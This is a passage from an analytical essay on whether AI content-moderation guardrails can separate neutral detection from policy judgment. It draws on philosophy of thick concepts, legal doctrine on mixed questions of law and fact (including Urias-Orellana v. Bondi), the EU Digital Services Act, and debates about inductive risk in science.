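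Philosophers have found gaps in the argument. McDowell aimed it at non-cognitivists, who think moral judgments express attitudes such as approval instead of beliefs. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, finds that it assumes too much about what non-cognitivists must accept. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka show that a word can have separate evaluative and descriptive parts even if an outsider can't apply it. On their analysis, to call a distribution of goods "just" is to say, roughly, that it is good because of certain features of how it distributes things, without specifying which. Nobody can therefore identify the just distributions without knowing which features make a distribution good.

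This is a fair answer about the word's meaning, but it doesn't help the engineer. A detection layer needs a neutral description that covers the same cases as the word, and Elstein and Hurka give up such a description.

### Detaching the evaluation

Simon Blackburn thinks that the description and the attitude are distinct, and that people need them to be. One of his examples is "cute", said of an adult woman to express admiration for an infantile, unthreatening appearance. He argues that nobody could criticise the admiration without being able to separate it from the appearance. He also points out that "frugal" is usually a compliment but becomes a criticism when said of someone whose main job is hospitality. This is much like a policy flip, in which the same finding gets the opposite verdict.

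If Blackburn is right, a team could build a neutral classifier for many thick words, but only with the right labels. Annotators who answer "Is this lewd?" may report the description and their disapproval together. The team would have to ask something like "Does this contain an overt sexual display?" and leave the disapproval to the policy. It couldn't just tell operators to ignore the disapproval in old labels, because people's attitudes affect which things they apply a word to. Blackburn's phrase for this is "evaluation drives extension". Two annotators who see the same display may disagree about whether it is lewd because only one of them minds it.

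Pekka Väyrynen, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, separates the evaluation from the word in a different way. He thinks the overall praise or blame usually isn't part of what makes a thick word true of something. Speakers convey it in the background, because everyone knows that people who use the word mostly share a certain outlook. His evidence is that speakers can withdraw the evaluation. Someone can say without contradiction that Isolde is chaste, whether or not that is a good thing. Another speaker might complain that this year's carnival wasn't lewd and hope for better next year.

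On this view, a classifier's "lewd" flag could be true without being a condemnation. The carnival's organisers could use it to find acts to book. The builder might only need to state in the documentation that a flag implies no disapproval.

The difficulty is again in the training labels. Väyrynen also observes that people who reject an outlook avoid its vocabulary. Someone who sees no virtue in chastity is reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to say that she isn't, or even to ask whether she is. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with blasphemy might similarly resist the question "Is this post blasphemous?" and answer "no" or skip it. If enough annotators did so, the labels would mostly reflect people who accept the outlook, and the classifier would learn what those people count as blasphemous. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but Väyrynen's theory of meaning doesn't rule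 it out.

His view also allows a word's meaning to include some evaluation. Elstein and Hurka analyse courage as accepting harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than the harm. On this analysis, even someone who doesn't want to praise courage must decide which goals are good before calling an act courageous. "Exploitation" seems to work the same way, if it means taking unfair advantage of someone. Detecting exploitation would then require judging what is unfair, even without condemning it.

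There is also a little experimental evidence. The encyclopedia reports that Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter (2020) found a thick word's evaluation harder to separate from the word than an ordinary conversational hint would be, which counts against one version of Blackburn's view. Their work also suggests that the evaluation is harder to cancel for negative words than for positive ones, and guardrail taxonomies consist almost entirely of negative words.

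### Describing what people condemn

A detector could also report only what some group of people would condemn, not what is actually wrong. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues described Delphi this way. Delphi was a model from the Allen Institute for AI that answered questions about everyday conduct. They called it "the first unified model of descriptive ethics", meaning that it captured people's moral opinions, not moral truths. They trained it on existing collections of judgments, drawn partly from the discussion site Reddit.

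Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that Delphi was normative whatever its makers intended. When it was asked about drinking coffee as a Mormon, its output was "you shouldn't", which is an instruction and not a survey result. For drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral, its output was "It's bad". Three of Delphi's makers had also used their own judgment to mark some of its answers as approximately correct, whereas a pollster would have checked them against what people think.

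Their other main objection is to averaging people's moral judgments. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, since there is no measurement to check a moral answer against. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share. A survey should record both the prejudice and the disagreement about it, but a model that gives one answer to each question can express only one view, which will tend to be the majority's.

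Delphi's makers maintained that its judgments were descriptive. Their paper notes that the judgments mainly reflect English-speaking culture in the present-day United States, and the public demo carried a notice that people should not use its outputs as advice. They still called the judgments descriptive in a revised 2022 paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, but conceded that Delphi had pervasive biases and inconsistencies.

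Talat and colleagues are right about Delphi's answers, but their claim that "the very act of providing ethical judgments" is normative goes too far if it covers predictions of other people's judgments. A pollster can report that 70% of Americans disapprove of something without disapproving of it. If Delphi had predicted that 70% of a named group would object, it would have been describing the group's views, and readers could have seen that the group was divided.

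A toxicity score can be descriptive in the same way. If 0.3 means that three in ten crowd workers would call a comment toxic, an operator who despises their opinions can still accept the number as true, but may have little use for it. Blocking a comment because crowd workers object to it is a moral decision, and a neutral report of their objections leaves that decision to the operator. The problem arises when the builder stops mentioning the crowd workers and calls the number the probability of harm.

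### Contested constructs

Even a guardrail that only predicts annotators' answers depends on what someone asked them. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach borrow the social sciences' distinction between a construct and its measurement. Researchers can't observe socioeconomic status directly, for example, so they infer it from things such as income and education. Some constructs are also contested. People disagree about what fairness is, and they would still disagree even with perfect instruments.

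The same reasoning applies to toxicity. Suppose one team asks annotators whether a comment is rude, and another asks whether it demeans a group. An angry, profane complaint from a victim of police violence is toxic by the first definition but not the second. A polite paragraph arguing that some ethnic group is naturally stupid may be toxic only by the second. Even if each team trained a perfectly calibrated detector, the two detectors would score both comments differently. People argue over whether moderation should protect civility or equal standing, and a team that picks one definition and calls the result "toxicity" has settled part of that argument for every operator who uses its scores.

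A builder can avoid some of this by choosing more descriptive names. Calling a score "rudeness as judged by these annotators" avoids any claim about what toxicity is. The builder could also report demeaning content separately and let each operator combine the two scores. But rudeness is also a thick concept, so the builder may have to break it down further. Perhaps this ends at questions like whether a comment contains a swear word, which people can agree on even if they disagree about moderation. It is less clear that the answers to such questions could ever establish whether a comment is demeaning.

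### How much follows

Concluding from these arguments that neutral detection is impossible requires several premises that are hard to defend together. One is that every finding a policy could use is evaluative, and the lit cigarette in the ashtray is a counterexample. Someone chose to ask about cigarettes, but the answer "yes, there is a cigarette" doesn't contain that choice, just as a thermometer's reading doesn't contain the judgment that temperature was worth measuring.

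A more careful version would claim only that no detector can be neutral about thick categories like exploitation. This requires McDowell's step 3 to hold for those categories. It also requires that no list of neutral attributes match the community's verdicts closely enough for practical use. That is a stronger requirement than philosophers usually make, because an operator may be content with a list that matches 97 times in 100. Finally, predicting what other people would condemn must not count as neutral, but the pollster example suggests that it can.

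The weak conclusion, that many current categories are not neutral, needs much weaker assumptions. Suppose two people agree on every plain fact about a post, including what it says, who posted it and who is likely to see it, but label it differently because they disagree about what is acceptable. If a detector learned from labels like theirs and reports its output simply as "hateful", the report contains a judgment. This can be true even if McDowell is wrong, and even if Väyrynen is right about what the words mean, because it depends only on how people apply them.

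The claim that harm categories already contain judgments has to be established separately for each category. It is very plausible for hate speech and exploitation, and implausible for license plates. Sexual content probably falls in between, since people with opposed policies can agree that a picture shows a nude body but not that it is suggestive. If only some categories contain judgments, builders can replace those categories with narrower questions that don't, provided that the questions still capture what operators wanted the categories for.

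## The case from law that the line allocates authority

Courts often use words that describe and judge at once, such as "negligent", "reasonable" and "persecution". They apply these words without first separating the description from the judgment, by dividing up the decisions. One person decides what happened, another decides what the law is, and further rules settle which of them decides whether what happened was negligent. On the third view of guardrails, the line between detection and policy also divides up decisions, and it could do so without marking a boundary between facts and values.

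Proctor's *Law and Fact in Administration* splits a legal decision into three steps: finding what happened, stating the rule, and concluding what follows from those facts under that rule. The last step is sometimes mechanical. If the law gives extra pay to reservists who serve during a declared national emergency, and Petty Officer Feliciano served during one, he gets the extra pay. But suppose a rule covers land "adjacent" to a railroad, and "adjacent" can be defined no more precisely than "near or touching." Even when everyone knows the distance and the definition, someone still has to judge whether a point five miles from the line of a forty-mile railroad is adjacent to it.

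Officials often have to make a fourth decision, which is what to do. If Congress authorises an agency to act "in the public interest", several actions may qualify, and the agency has to pick one. A guardrail's operator makes the same kind of decision when choosing whether to block a post, add a warning or send it to a human.

The steps are hard to tell apart because a legal rule can be as specific as a verdict. Proctor takes an example from the US tax authority's guidance. Donna Lee sells cars for Bob Blue six days a week, needs the sales manager's approval for her appraisals, reports on her leads, and earns a commission. Under the guidance, Donna is Bob's employee. That is a statement of law when Donna is hypothetical, but in a lawsuit about a real Donna the same words sound like a fact about her and Bob, even though they also contain a legal conclusion. Courts have at different times treated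 who is an employee as a question of law, a question of fact, and a mixed question.

A detector's finding that a post is harassment resembles the finding that Donna is an employee. The detector has already applied some test of harassment to the post's contents, even though its finding sounds like a description of the post.

### Mixed questions

In American law, a mixed question of law and fact is the question of how a settled rule applies to settled facts. In *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), the Supreme Court defined it as whether the rule of law "as applied to the established facts" is violated.

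The term "mixed question of law and fact" is misleading, as Newman (2026) explains in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*. Newman, a federal judge for more than fifty years, says that such a question combines law and fact, but the two stay distinct rather than blending like gin and vermouth in a martini. More than 10,000 court opinions use the phrase, but federal courts still disagree about what it means and who should answer such questions.

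In a trial without a jury, the judge finds the facts, states the law, and applies the law to the facts. In a jury trial, the jury finds the facts and the judge states the law, but either could plausibly apply it. Newman describes three ways to assign that last step.

A judge can ask the jury for special verdicts, which are answers to specific factual questions, and then apply the law to those answers. This closely resembles the attribute design for guardrails, in which code takes the judge's place. Courts use special verdicts relatively rarely. Even a seemingly simple question, such as whether the defendant injured the plaintiff, involves many smaller ones about where the witnesses stood, how much light there was, and whether any witness had a reason to lie.

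Alternatively, the judge can tell the jury beforehand what follows from every set of facts it might find. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought in 1881 that this was entirely possible. In 1924 the torts scholar Francis Bohlen answered that nobody can anticipate the innumerable combinations of circumstances. Software has an advantage here because it can cover all $2^7 = 128$ combinations of answers to the seven yes-or-no questions in the cigarette example. But Bohlen's objection also applies to circumstances that nobody thought to ask about, and more computing power doesn't solve that problem.

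The judge usually explains the law in fairly general language, and the jury finds the facts, applies the law and returns a verdict. A guardrail with the policy in its prompt works much like this. In both cases an outsider learns the verdict but not which findings produced it.

### Who has the last word

When the losing side appeals a trial court's decision, the appeals court has to decide how much to trust that decision, using what lawyers call standards of review. Under *de novo* review, it decides the question afresh. Under review for clear error, it lets the decision stand unless it is firmly convinced that the trial court made a mistake. *All Mixed Up About Mixed Questions* (Warner, 2005) describes these standards as a way of dividing authority among different parts of the judiciary. Appeals courts defer to trial courts on the facts, mainly because trial courts saw and heard the witnesses,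 while appeals judges have only a written record. Appeals judges get the last word on the law because they have legal expertise, more time to think, and a view of many cases.

These reasons don't settle who should have the last word on a mixed question, and Newman traces the indirect route by which American courts reached an answer. In *United States v. McConney* (1984), a federal appeals court reviewed a ruling on whether an emergency had excused the police from an ordinary rule about searches. Judge William Norris reasoned that appeals courts should defer to the trial court when applying the law draws on experience of how people behave, but should decide for themselves when it requires judgment about "the values that animate legal principles". A builder who followed Norris would leave the value-laden applications to whoever is responsible for the policy, whereas a detector that reports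 "exploitation" makes such an application itself.

The next year, the Supreme Court was franker about the purpose of these labels in *Miller v. Fenton*, a case about whether a confession was voluntary. It said that labeling an issue a question of law, a question of fact or a mixed question is sometimes "as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis", and that the choice had at times depended on which judge or jury was better placed to decide the issue.

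In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), the Court adopted a general test for mixed questions: whether answering one "entails primarily legal or factual work". The case was about whether a creditor in a bankruptcy counted as an insider. By the time it reached the Court, the issue had narrowed to whether he had bought his claim from the seller as a stranger would have. The Court thought that was about as factual as a mixed question could sound, so it required deference to the bankruptcy court.

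*Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024) seemed to go the other way. An immigration judge had ruled that deporting a man would not cause his son enough hardship to meet the statutory standard, and the law allowed courts to review only questions of law. The Supreme Court held that applying the hardship standard to the facts was a question of law, so a court could review the ruling, but that a question this close to the facts called for more deference. The Court therefore treated the same judgment as law when deciding whether it could be reviewed, but as closer to fact when deciding how strictly. Newman found this language hard to reconcile with the 2018 test. He thinks *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) removed the doubt, because the Court repeated the test and said that appeals courts should usually defer when the tribunal below had to weigh evidence and judge credibility.

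In 2005, when lower courts were already testing whether a question is primarily factual, Warner raised a good objection to the test. Suppose someone trips on a sidewalk and sues. If the two sides disagree about whether the sidewalk had a crack, the dispute is mostly factual and the appeals court defers. If the owner admits the crack but says that reasonable care didn't require a warning, the dispute looks mostly legal and the appeals court decides afresh. But the question in both cases is whether the owner took reasonable care, and it would be odd for the answer to get more or less scrutiny depending on what else the parties disputed.

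Warner also compares negligence with probable cause, the grounds police need for a search. Both depend on whether someone acted reasonably given what they knew, and he sees no analytical difference between them. Yet appeals courts defer on negligence and review probable cause afresh. Newman tentatively suggests that courts want clear precedents to guide the police but don't think it important, or perhaps even practical, to write precise guidance for everyone who might cause an accident. If he is right, the amount of deference depends partly on where courts want general guidance, and one couldn't predict it from how much of the question is factual.

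### Urias-Orellana v. Bondi

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), decided on March 4, isolates the applying step unusually well, because nobody disputed what had happened.

Douglas Humberto Urias-Orellana testified that a hitman from his hometown in El Salvador had targeted him since 2016, when the hitman shot two of Urias-Orellana's half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. Urias-Orellana moved around the country several times with his wife and child. After each move, men demanded money and warned that he would end up like his brothers if he didn't pay. One of them assaulted him during a short visit home. In 2021, soon after his fourth move, he heard that men had been asking around town about new arrivals, and the family left for the United States.

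They applied for asylum, which the government may grant to someone who cannot or will not return home because of persecution, or a well-founded fear of it, on grounds such as religion or political opinion. An immigration judge in Boston believed Urias-Orellana's testimony. But the regional appeals court had held that death threats amount to past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm". The judge noted that Urias-Orellana had submitted no medical or psychological evaluation, and concluded that the threats didn't meet the test. He also found the evidence of future danger too weak, because the family had often been safe after moving and the trouble returned when Urias-Orellana went back to his hometown or nearby. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions within the Justice Department, agreed.

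The family then went to the federal courts. The statute makes the agency's "findings of fact" conclusive unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to disagree, a standard lawyers call substantial-evidence review. Nobody doubted that this standard covered what the hitman did, but courts disagreed about whether it also covered the judgment that what he did wasn't persecution. Five federal appeals courts deferred to the agency on both. Six deferred on the facts but decided the legal conclusions afresh, though the Supreme Court noted that even those six sometimes failed to separate the two and deferred on everything.

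In *Courts Must Defer to Immigration Judges on Asylum, Justices Say*, Wise (2026) reports that the family's lawyers argued that deference abandoned the courts' proper role in deciding what satisfies the legal standard. The Justice Department argued for efficiency. Both arguments are about who should decide, and neither depends on what kind of thing persecution is.

All nine justices sided with the government. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson accepted that the decision "turns on more than just the facts", because someone has to apply the legal standard to them, but she held that Congress meant courts to defer to the agency on that application too. Her main evidence was a 1992 case, *INS v. Elias-Zacarias*, in which the Court had deferred to the agency about a Guatemalan who refused to join a guerrilla group. Four years later Congress wrote language very similar to the Court's into the statute.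 She added that asylum decisions mostly require findings about an applicant's experiences, and that even an immigration judge who accepts the testimony must first decide that it is credible. This last reason carries less weight here because, once the testimony was accepted, the appeals judges could have applied the same test to it themselves.

The Court didn't review the test itself. The family had not challenged the requirement of significant suffering or harm, and the government agreed that courts decide purely legal questions about the standard for themselves. Courts thus defer to the agency on what happened and on whether it amounts to persecution, but not on what "persecution" means.

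In *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access to Judicial Review*, Valdez (2026) objects that the 1992 case was instead about motive, specifically whether the guerrillas were acting because of the man's political opinion. Courts have generally treated motive as purely factual. The Court's own account of the case gives this objection some support, since it quotes the earlier opinion on whether the guerrillas would persecute him "because of" his views. But Valdez overstates the Court's opinion in writing that it found the persecution question "strictly factual". The Court admitted that the answer involves legal judgment and still told appeals courts to defer to that answer.

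Sarah Paoletti, who directs an immigration law clinic, makes a different criticism in The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026). Two months after the decision, the Board of Immigration Appeals reviewed an immigration judge's ruling that protected a transgender woman from Jamaica. The Board deferred to the judge on how likely mistreatment was and what form it would take, then decided afresh whether the mistreatment would be torture, and the government won. Paoletti thinks the Board reviews its own judges by one standard while the government asks the courts to use another. The difference could be justified if a Board may supervise its own judges more closely than a court supervises the Board. That seems fair, but it means the strictness of review depends on the relationship between the two decision-makers, because whether mistreatment is bad enough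 to count as torture is the same sort of question whoever reviews the answer.

Deference also reduces consistency. Paoletti cites scholars who call the asylum system "refugee roulette" because the outcome depends so much on which judge hears the case. If appeals courts overturn only unreasonable answers, they can uphold opposite answers from two immigration judges on nearly identical facts.

### Whether law and fact differ in kind

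Some scholars go further than the Court did in *Miller v. Fenton* and say that the line between law and fact only allocates authority. In *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*, first published in 2003, Pardo and Allen (2017) deny that questions of law and fact differ in what they are about, in how people come to know the answers, or in any other analytical way. They think the labels assign decisions to people for pragmatic reasons. Three things influence which label a question gets: the relationship between judge and jury, conventional ideas about what "law" and "fact" mean, and whether the matter is general or specific to one event.

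The argument relies on the observation that law, like fact, is something people find out. A judge who asks what a legislature meant by a statute reads its text and records, then infers what certain people intended. A historian investigating a fact might do the same.

Proctor mostly accepts this but thinks the line is worth drawing carefully. She favours treating the distinction as "not a theory of epistemology but a theory of authority". A proposition counts as law only if the decision-maker can derive it from an authoritative source such as a statute. Where the source doesn't settle the matter, the judgment needed to apply it is a question of fact and belongs to the fact-finder. She notes that the administrative-law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis would have called that judgment a question of law, and that Jeffrey Pojanowski's approach would make it a question of policy.

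*Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law* replies to Pardo and Allen by appealing to types of inference. It accepts their criticism as general philosophy but finds that judges consistently treat questions as factual when they require inductive inference about the events in dispute, and as legal otherwise. Inductive inference here means reasoning from evidence to what probably happened. This distinction sorts the easy cases well. But when both sides in a negligence suit agree about what happened, the jury still decides whether the defendant was careless, even though nobody needs to infer anything about the events. Either that is a question of law that juries answer, or the pattern has a large exception.

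Another reply distinguishes legal from non-legal facts. Smith (2009), in *The Analytic Distinction between Questions of Fact and Questions of Law*, proposes as a starting point that a question is one of law if nobody can answer it without relying on propositions of law. He also argues that the pragmatic view is circular. On that view, courts step in whenever they are better placed to decide, and he thinks they can be better placed only because the question is legal. But a court may also be better placed because it can keep many similar decisions consistent.

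Smith also points out that the world contains endless facts and people need legal concepts to pick out the relevant ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants neutral findings. A court hearing a trespass case looks for "land", and a meadow clearly qualifies, but ordinary language doesn't settle whether the surface of Mars does. Whoever writes the questions for an attribute-based guardrail faces the same difficulty in choosing and applying concepts.

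Courts in England and Australia have even treated the application of evaluative words as a question of fact. *Brutus v Cozens* (1973) concerned whether an anti-apartheid protester's disruption of a tennis match at Wimbledon was "insulting" behaviour. The House of Lords held that the meaning of an ordinary English word is not a question of law. Smith reports a similar Australian doctrine. If a statute uses a word in its ordinary sense and the facts could reasonably fall under it, whether they do is a question of fact. A guardrail's taxonomy could easily include "insulting". Classifying the question as factual determined who would answer it, but whoever did so still had to judge the protester's behaviour.

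Newman, by contrast, thinks the applying step is a legal task however many facts a case contains, because applying a broad standard makes its meaning more specific. A ruling that these threats were not persecution, for example, slightly clarifies what counts as persecution.

Warner thinks this is true of only some applications. In *All Mixed Up About Statutes* (2022), written after he had become a trial judge, he proposes asking whether the decision could refine the statute in a way that applies to other cases. If it could, the court is interpreting the law, and higher courts should not defer to it. Otherwise, the court is only applying the law, and whoever finds the facts should usually make the decision.

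His examples make the test fairly easy to use. A man in Virginia robbed a restaurant by pointing something that looked like a gun, and the state convicted him of possessing a firearm. An appeals court reversed the conviction because a "firearm" in that statute had to be an object designed to fire a projectile by an explosion, and nobody had shown that this one was. That holding also applies to later robbers who use replicas. In a California case, a juvenile hit someone who couldn't see out of one swollen eye for two days, had blurred vision for two weeks, and still had visible bruises after three months. The appeals court thought it was a close call whether this was "serious bodily injury" and deferred to the trial judge. Its decision gives later courts very little guidance, except on injuries almost exactly like this one.

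The test isn't quite independent of allocation, though. The California court could have announced that losing the use of an eye for two days is always serious injury, which would have governed other cases. Courts can often refine a word if they are willing to, and Newman's comparison of negligence with probable cause suggests that their willingness varies. In *Urias-Orellana*, an appeals court free to decide afresh might have held that repeated death threats from people who have already shot the applicant's brothers are persecution even without a medical report. Deferential review will produce fewer holdings that refine the standard in this way.

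Pardo and Allen seem right that the labels "law" and "fact" do much to allocate authority, but wrong if they mean that no real difference underlies the labels. Whether a man fired a gun and whether the statute covers replicas are different questions, and one can work on either without answering the other. The distinction is hardest to draw in applying the law to the facts, which can reasonably be called either. Most of a guardrail's disputed categories also involve this step.

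### Finding, applying and reviewing in a guardrail

The two-layer picture of a guardrail has one layer that detects and one that decides, but a guardrail has four jobs. The main designs assign these jobs differently.

| Job | Fixed categories | Attributes and rules | Policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding what the content contains | The model, without a separate report | The model, as separate answers | The model, without a separate report |
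| Stating the test | The builder, largely through training labels | The operator, in code | The operator, in prose |
| Applying the test | The model | The code | The model |
| Choosing what to do | The operator, through switches and thresholds | The operator | The operator |

With fixed categories, the operator mainly chooses what to do, which is the fourth of Proctor's decisions. The attributes column assumes plain questions, because an attribute such as "contains hate speech" would again leave the detector to apply the rule.

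Who holds authority also depends on how decisions are reviewed. Suppose users appeal 100 posts that a detector has flagged as hateful. The operator's reviewer disagrees with 30 of the flags, but thinks only 5 of those are flags that no reasonable moderator could defend. The reviewer would restore all 30 posts if deciding afresh, but only those 5 if deferring to the detector wherever its flag is defensible. Under deference, the other 25 stay blocked because the operator has accepted the detector's classification in place of its own judgment, even though the operator wrote the policy and the policy is the same in both cases.

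American practice suggests reviewing different kinds of decision with different strictness. A reviewer could defer somewhat to a finding that a post contains a particular word, provided someone has measured how accurately the detector makes such findings. The operator should decide afresh what its own policy means. Warner's test gives a usable procedure for reviewing how the policy was applied to a post. When a reviewer overturns a flag, the team asks whether the reason would decide other posts too. "Quoting a slur to report abuse is allowed" would, so it belongs in the policy. "This joke was crueller than it looked" probably wouldn't, so the reviewer can correct just that decision.

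The jobs can be reviewed separately only if the record keeps them separate. The EU's Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online intermediaries, already requires something like this. Under Article 17, a service that stores users' content and restricts some of it as illegal or as contrary to the service's terms must give the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement must include, as separate items, the restriction imposed, the facts and circumstances relied on, and the legal or contractual ground, with an explanation of why the content falls under that ground. The service must also disclose any use of automated means in making the decision.

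The facts and the grounds have to appear separately, and the explanation connecting them corresponds to the step of applying the rule to the facts. A social network might state that a post called the members of a religion vermin, cite its rule against dehumanising language, and explain that comparing people to vermin denies their humanity. A detector that outputs only "hate speech: 0.93" could help identify the ground but would supply none of the facts.

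Article 17 doesn't require separate people or models to produce the items, and it contains no test for what counts as a fact. A service that wrote "the post was hateful" under facts and circumstances would be stating a conclusion instead of a finding. The user would have grounds for complaint, because the Act requires the statement to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, but the Act leaves the boundary between findings and conclusions as unclear as American courts have. Article 17 also probably doesn't cover a guardrail that only stops a chatbot from answering, since the guardrail doesn't restrict content that the service stores for the user.

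### Where the analogy fails

The best reason for deferring to a jury is that it saw the witnesses testify. A detector has no similar advantage over a human reviewer, because it reads the same post and often less of the conversation around it. Juries also have a claim to judge conduct because they are the defendant's peers, and nobody has given a classifier that standing. The remaining reason to let most of a detector's decisions stand is that a platform can't have people decide millions of posts afresh, but that doesn't show a decision is right when someone appeals it.

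Warner quotes the legal scholar Richard Friedman's remark that a jury deciding what is reasonable makes "inarticulate law that is good for one case only". If one jury has a strange idea of reasonable care, the next defendant gets a different jury. But if a frozen detector draws the boundary of harassment in a strange place, it applies that boundary to every similar post, for every operator that uses it. By Warner's own test, the boundary looks much more like an interpretation than an application because it governs other cases, though it is still inarticulate because nobody can read it. This weakens the case for treating the detector like a jury and deferring to it on words like "harassment".

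The authority also has a different source. In *Urias-Orellana* the justices were interpreting a statute, which Congress could change. A guardrail's builder usually draws the line itself, by choosing what to call detection, and the operator accepts this by installing the product. The operator can switch to a competitor, which an asylum seeker can't do, but the people whose posts the guardrail blocks had no part in the builder's choice or the operator's.

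Finally, courts choose the law before they ask for findings. A judge who writes questions for a special verdict knows which legal test the answers must satisfy, and if an appeals court later adopts a different test, it can send the case back for more findings. Operators who swap policies, by contrast, want findings that will also serve policies nobody has written yet.

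## Whether reporting a score instead of a verdict keeps values out

A probability seems ideal for policies that nobody has written yet, because operators as different as the forum and the homework helper can later combine it with their own judgments of how serious each kind of mistake would be. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can likewise report how strong the evidence is and leave other people to judge how bad a mistake would be.

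### Accepting a hypothesis

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) starts from the fact that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should require much better evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Carl Hempel later called the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

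Rudner thought the argument from inductive risk was better than the familiar one that scientists choose their research problems for reasons of value. A scientist's reasons for studying cigarettes needn't affect the findings, but inductive risk affects which findings the scientist accepts. If a guardrail outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", whoever set the threshold between them has weighed false alarms against misses, perhaps without noticing.

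Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability may be high enough to inoculate a pet monkey but not a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for everyone, either the child's physician or the monkey's vet gets the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should either give both of them the probability or make a separate decision for each use. A guardrail that reports a score follows his first suggestion, and one that reads the operator's policy before returning a verdict follows his second.

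Rudner had already argued that scientists who report a probability still make a value judgment, only one step earlier, because determining that the probability is $p$ is just accepting the hypothesis that the probability is $p$. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's argument among the most serious objections to his own view, and admitted that the view's difficulties "may be fatal".

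A guardrail's network can compute a score of 0.3 without accepting anything, but its builder has to accept that the scores are accurate enough to release. Suppose the scores can be wrong by up to 0.1. A post that scores 0.15 could then have a true probability anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. The forum, with its threshold of 0.5, allows the post either way, but the homework helper's threshold of 0.1 falls inside that range, so the error could change its decision. Whether the detector is accurate enough therefore depends on whose mistakes the builder considers.

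The builder could publish the margin of error, the uncertainty about that margin, and so on. Each addition would usually affect decisions less than the one before, so this regress is less of a problem than it sounds. The stakes affect how carefully the builder checks the scores, but they don't have to raise or lower them.

Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results. The form matters for guardrails too, because a builder that has to report one of three labels instead of a number also has to decide where the middle label begins and ends.

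### Borderline cases

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found a problem that a margin of error doesn't solve, because it arises while scientists are still producing the data. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Regulators relied on it heavily. A pathologist reread the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists reread them for the paper industry in 1990. The three readings gave different tumour counts. By 1990 the field had a new classification system meant to make such readings clearer, but the seven still disagreed and settled the matter by majority vote.

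A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, and if that is a mistake, the public is harmed. One who counts them all as cancerous may cause unnecessary regulation, which industry pays for. Douglas uses this example to argue that scientists can't leave the consequences of error to whoever applies their results. Regulators who receive only a tumour rate don't know how many slides were doubtful, so they can't weigh the risk of error themselves.

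The training labels for a guardrail have the same problem. Suppose a detector can't tell 1,000 posts apart. Annotators agree that 200 are harmful and 700 are harmless, but can't decide about the other 100. If they are told to mark doubtful posts as unsafe, a well-trained detector scores every post 0.3. If they are told to mark doubtful posts as safe, it scores every post 0.2. An operator who blocks posts scoring above 0.25 would block all of them in the first case and none in the second. Each detector would pass a calibration test whose labels followed the same instructions as its training labels.

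Keeping annotators ignorant of what their labels are for probably wouldn't fully prevent this. Douglas considers a similar remedy, in which pathologists don't know which rats received dioxin, so that any tendency to overcount or undercount affects all the groups equally. It couldn't fully work for these slides, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline growths were in rats given those doses. Doubtful posts are probably also concentrated in certain kinds of writing, such as jokes, quotations and the slang of particular groups, so a rule about them would mostly affect the people who write those, whatever the annotators knew.

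### Hedged claims

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can avoid such value judgments by making their uncertainty explicit. They can weaken their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt, instead of choosing between two doubtful ones. Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which lets them give a range or an order of magnitude when the evidence doesn't support a precise probability. He therefore doesn't need Jeffrey's assumption that scientists can put a probability on everything.

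This is good advice for anyone who labels data. The pathologists could have reported how many of the seven called each growth malignant. In the 1,000-post example, the detector could report a 20% chance of agreed harm and a further 10% chance of disputed harm, and each operator could decide how to treat the disputed part. Hedging like this would spare annotators from needing a rule for doubtful posts, but they would still need a definition of harm, which also requires judgment.

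A reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the climate panel must "translate" its claims. With a guardrail, software has to do the translating, because a chatbot's user is waiting for an answer. An operator with no strong opinion about how to treat disputed harm will probably keep the builder's default, in which case the score records the value judgment but leaves it with the builder.

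### Costs inside the training

Jeffrey's proposal has one considerable advantage with machine learning, which is that the usual way of training a classifier doesn't require costs. For a post with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and score $f$, the standard loss is

$$-\,y\log f-(1-y)\log(1-f)$$

If a fraction $p$ of similar posts are harmful, the average loss is lowest when the detector's score $f$ equals $p$. Exaggerating the score therefore can't reduce the average loss, however bad the detector's builder thinks a missed threat would be.

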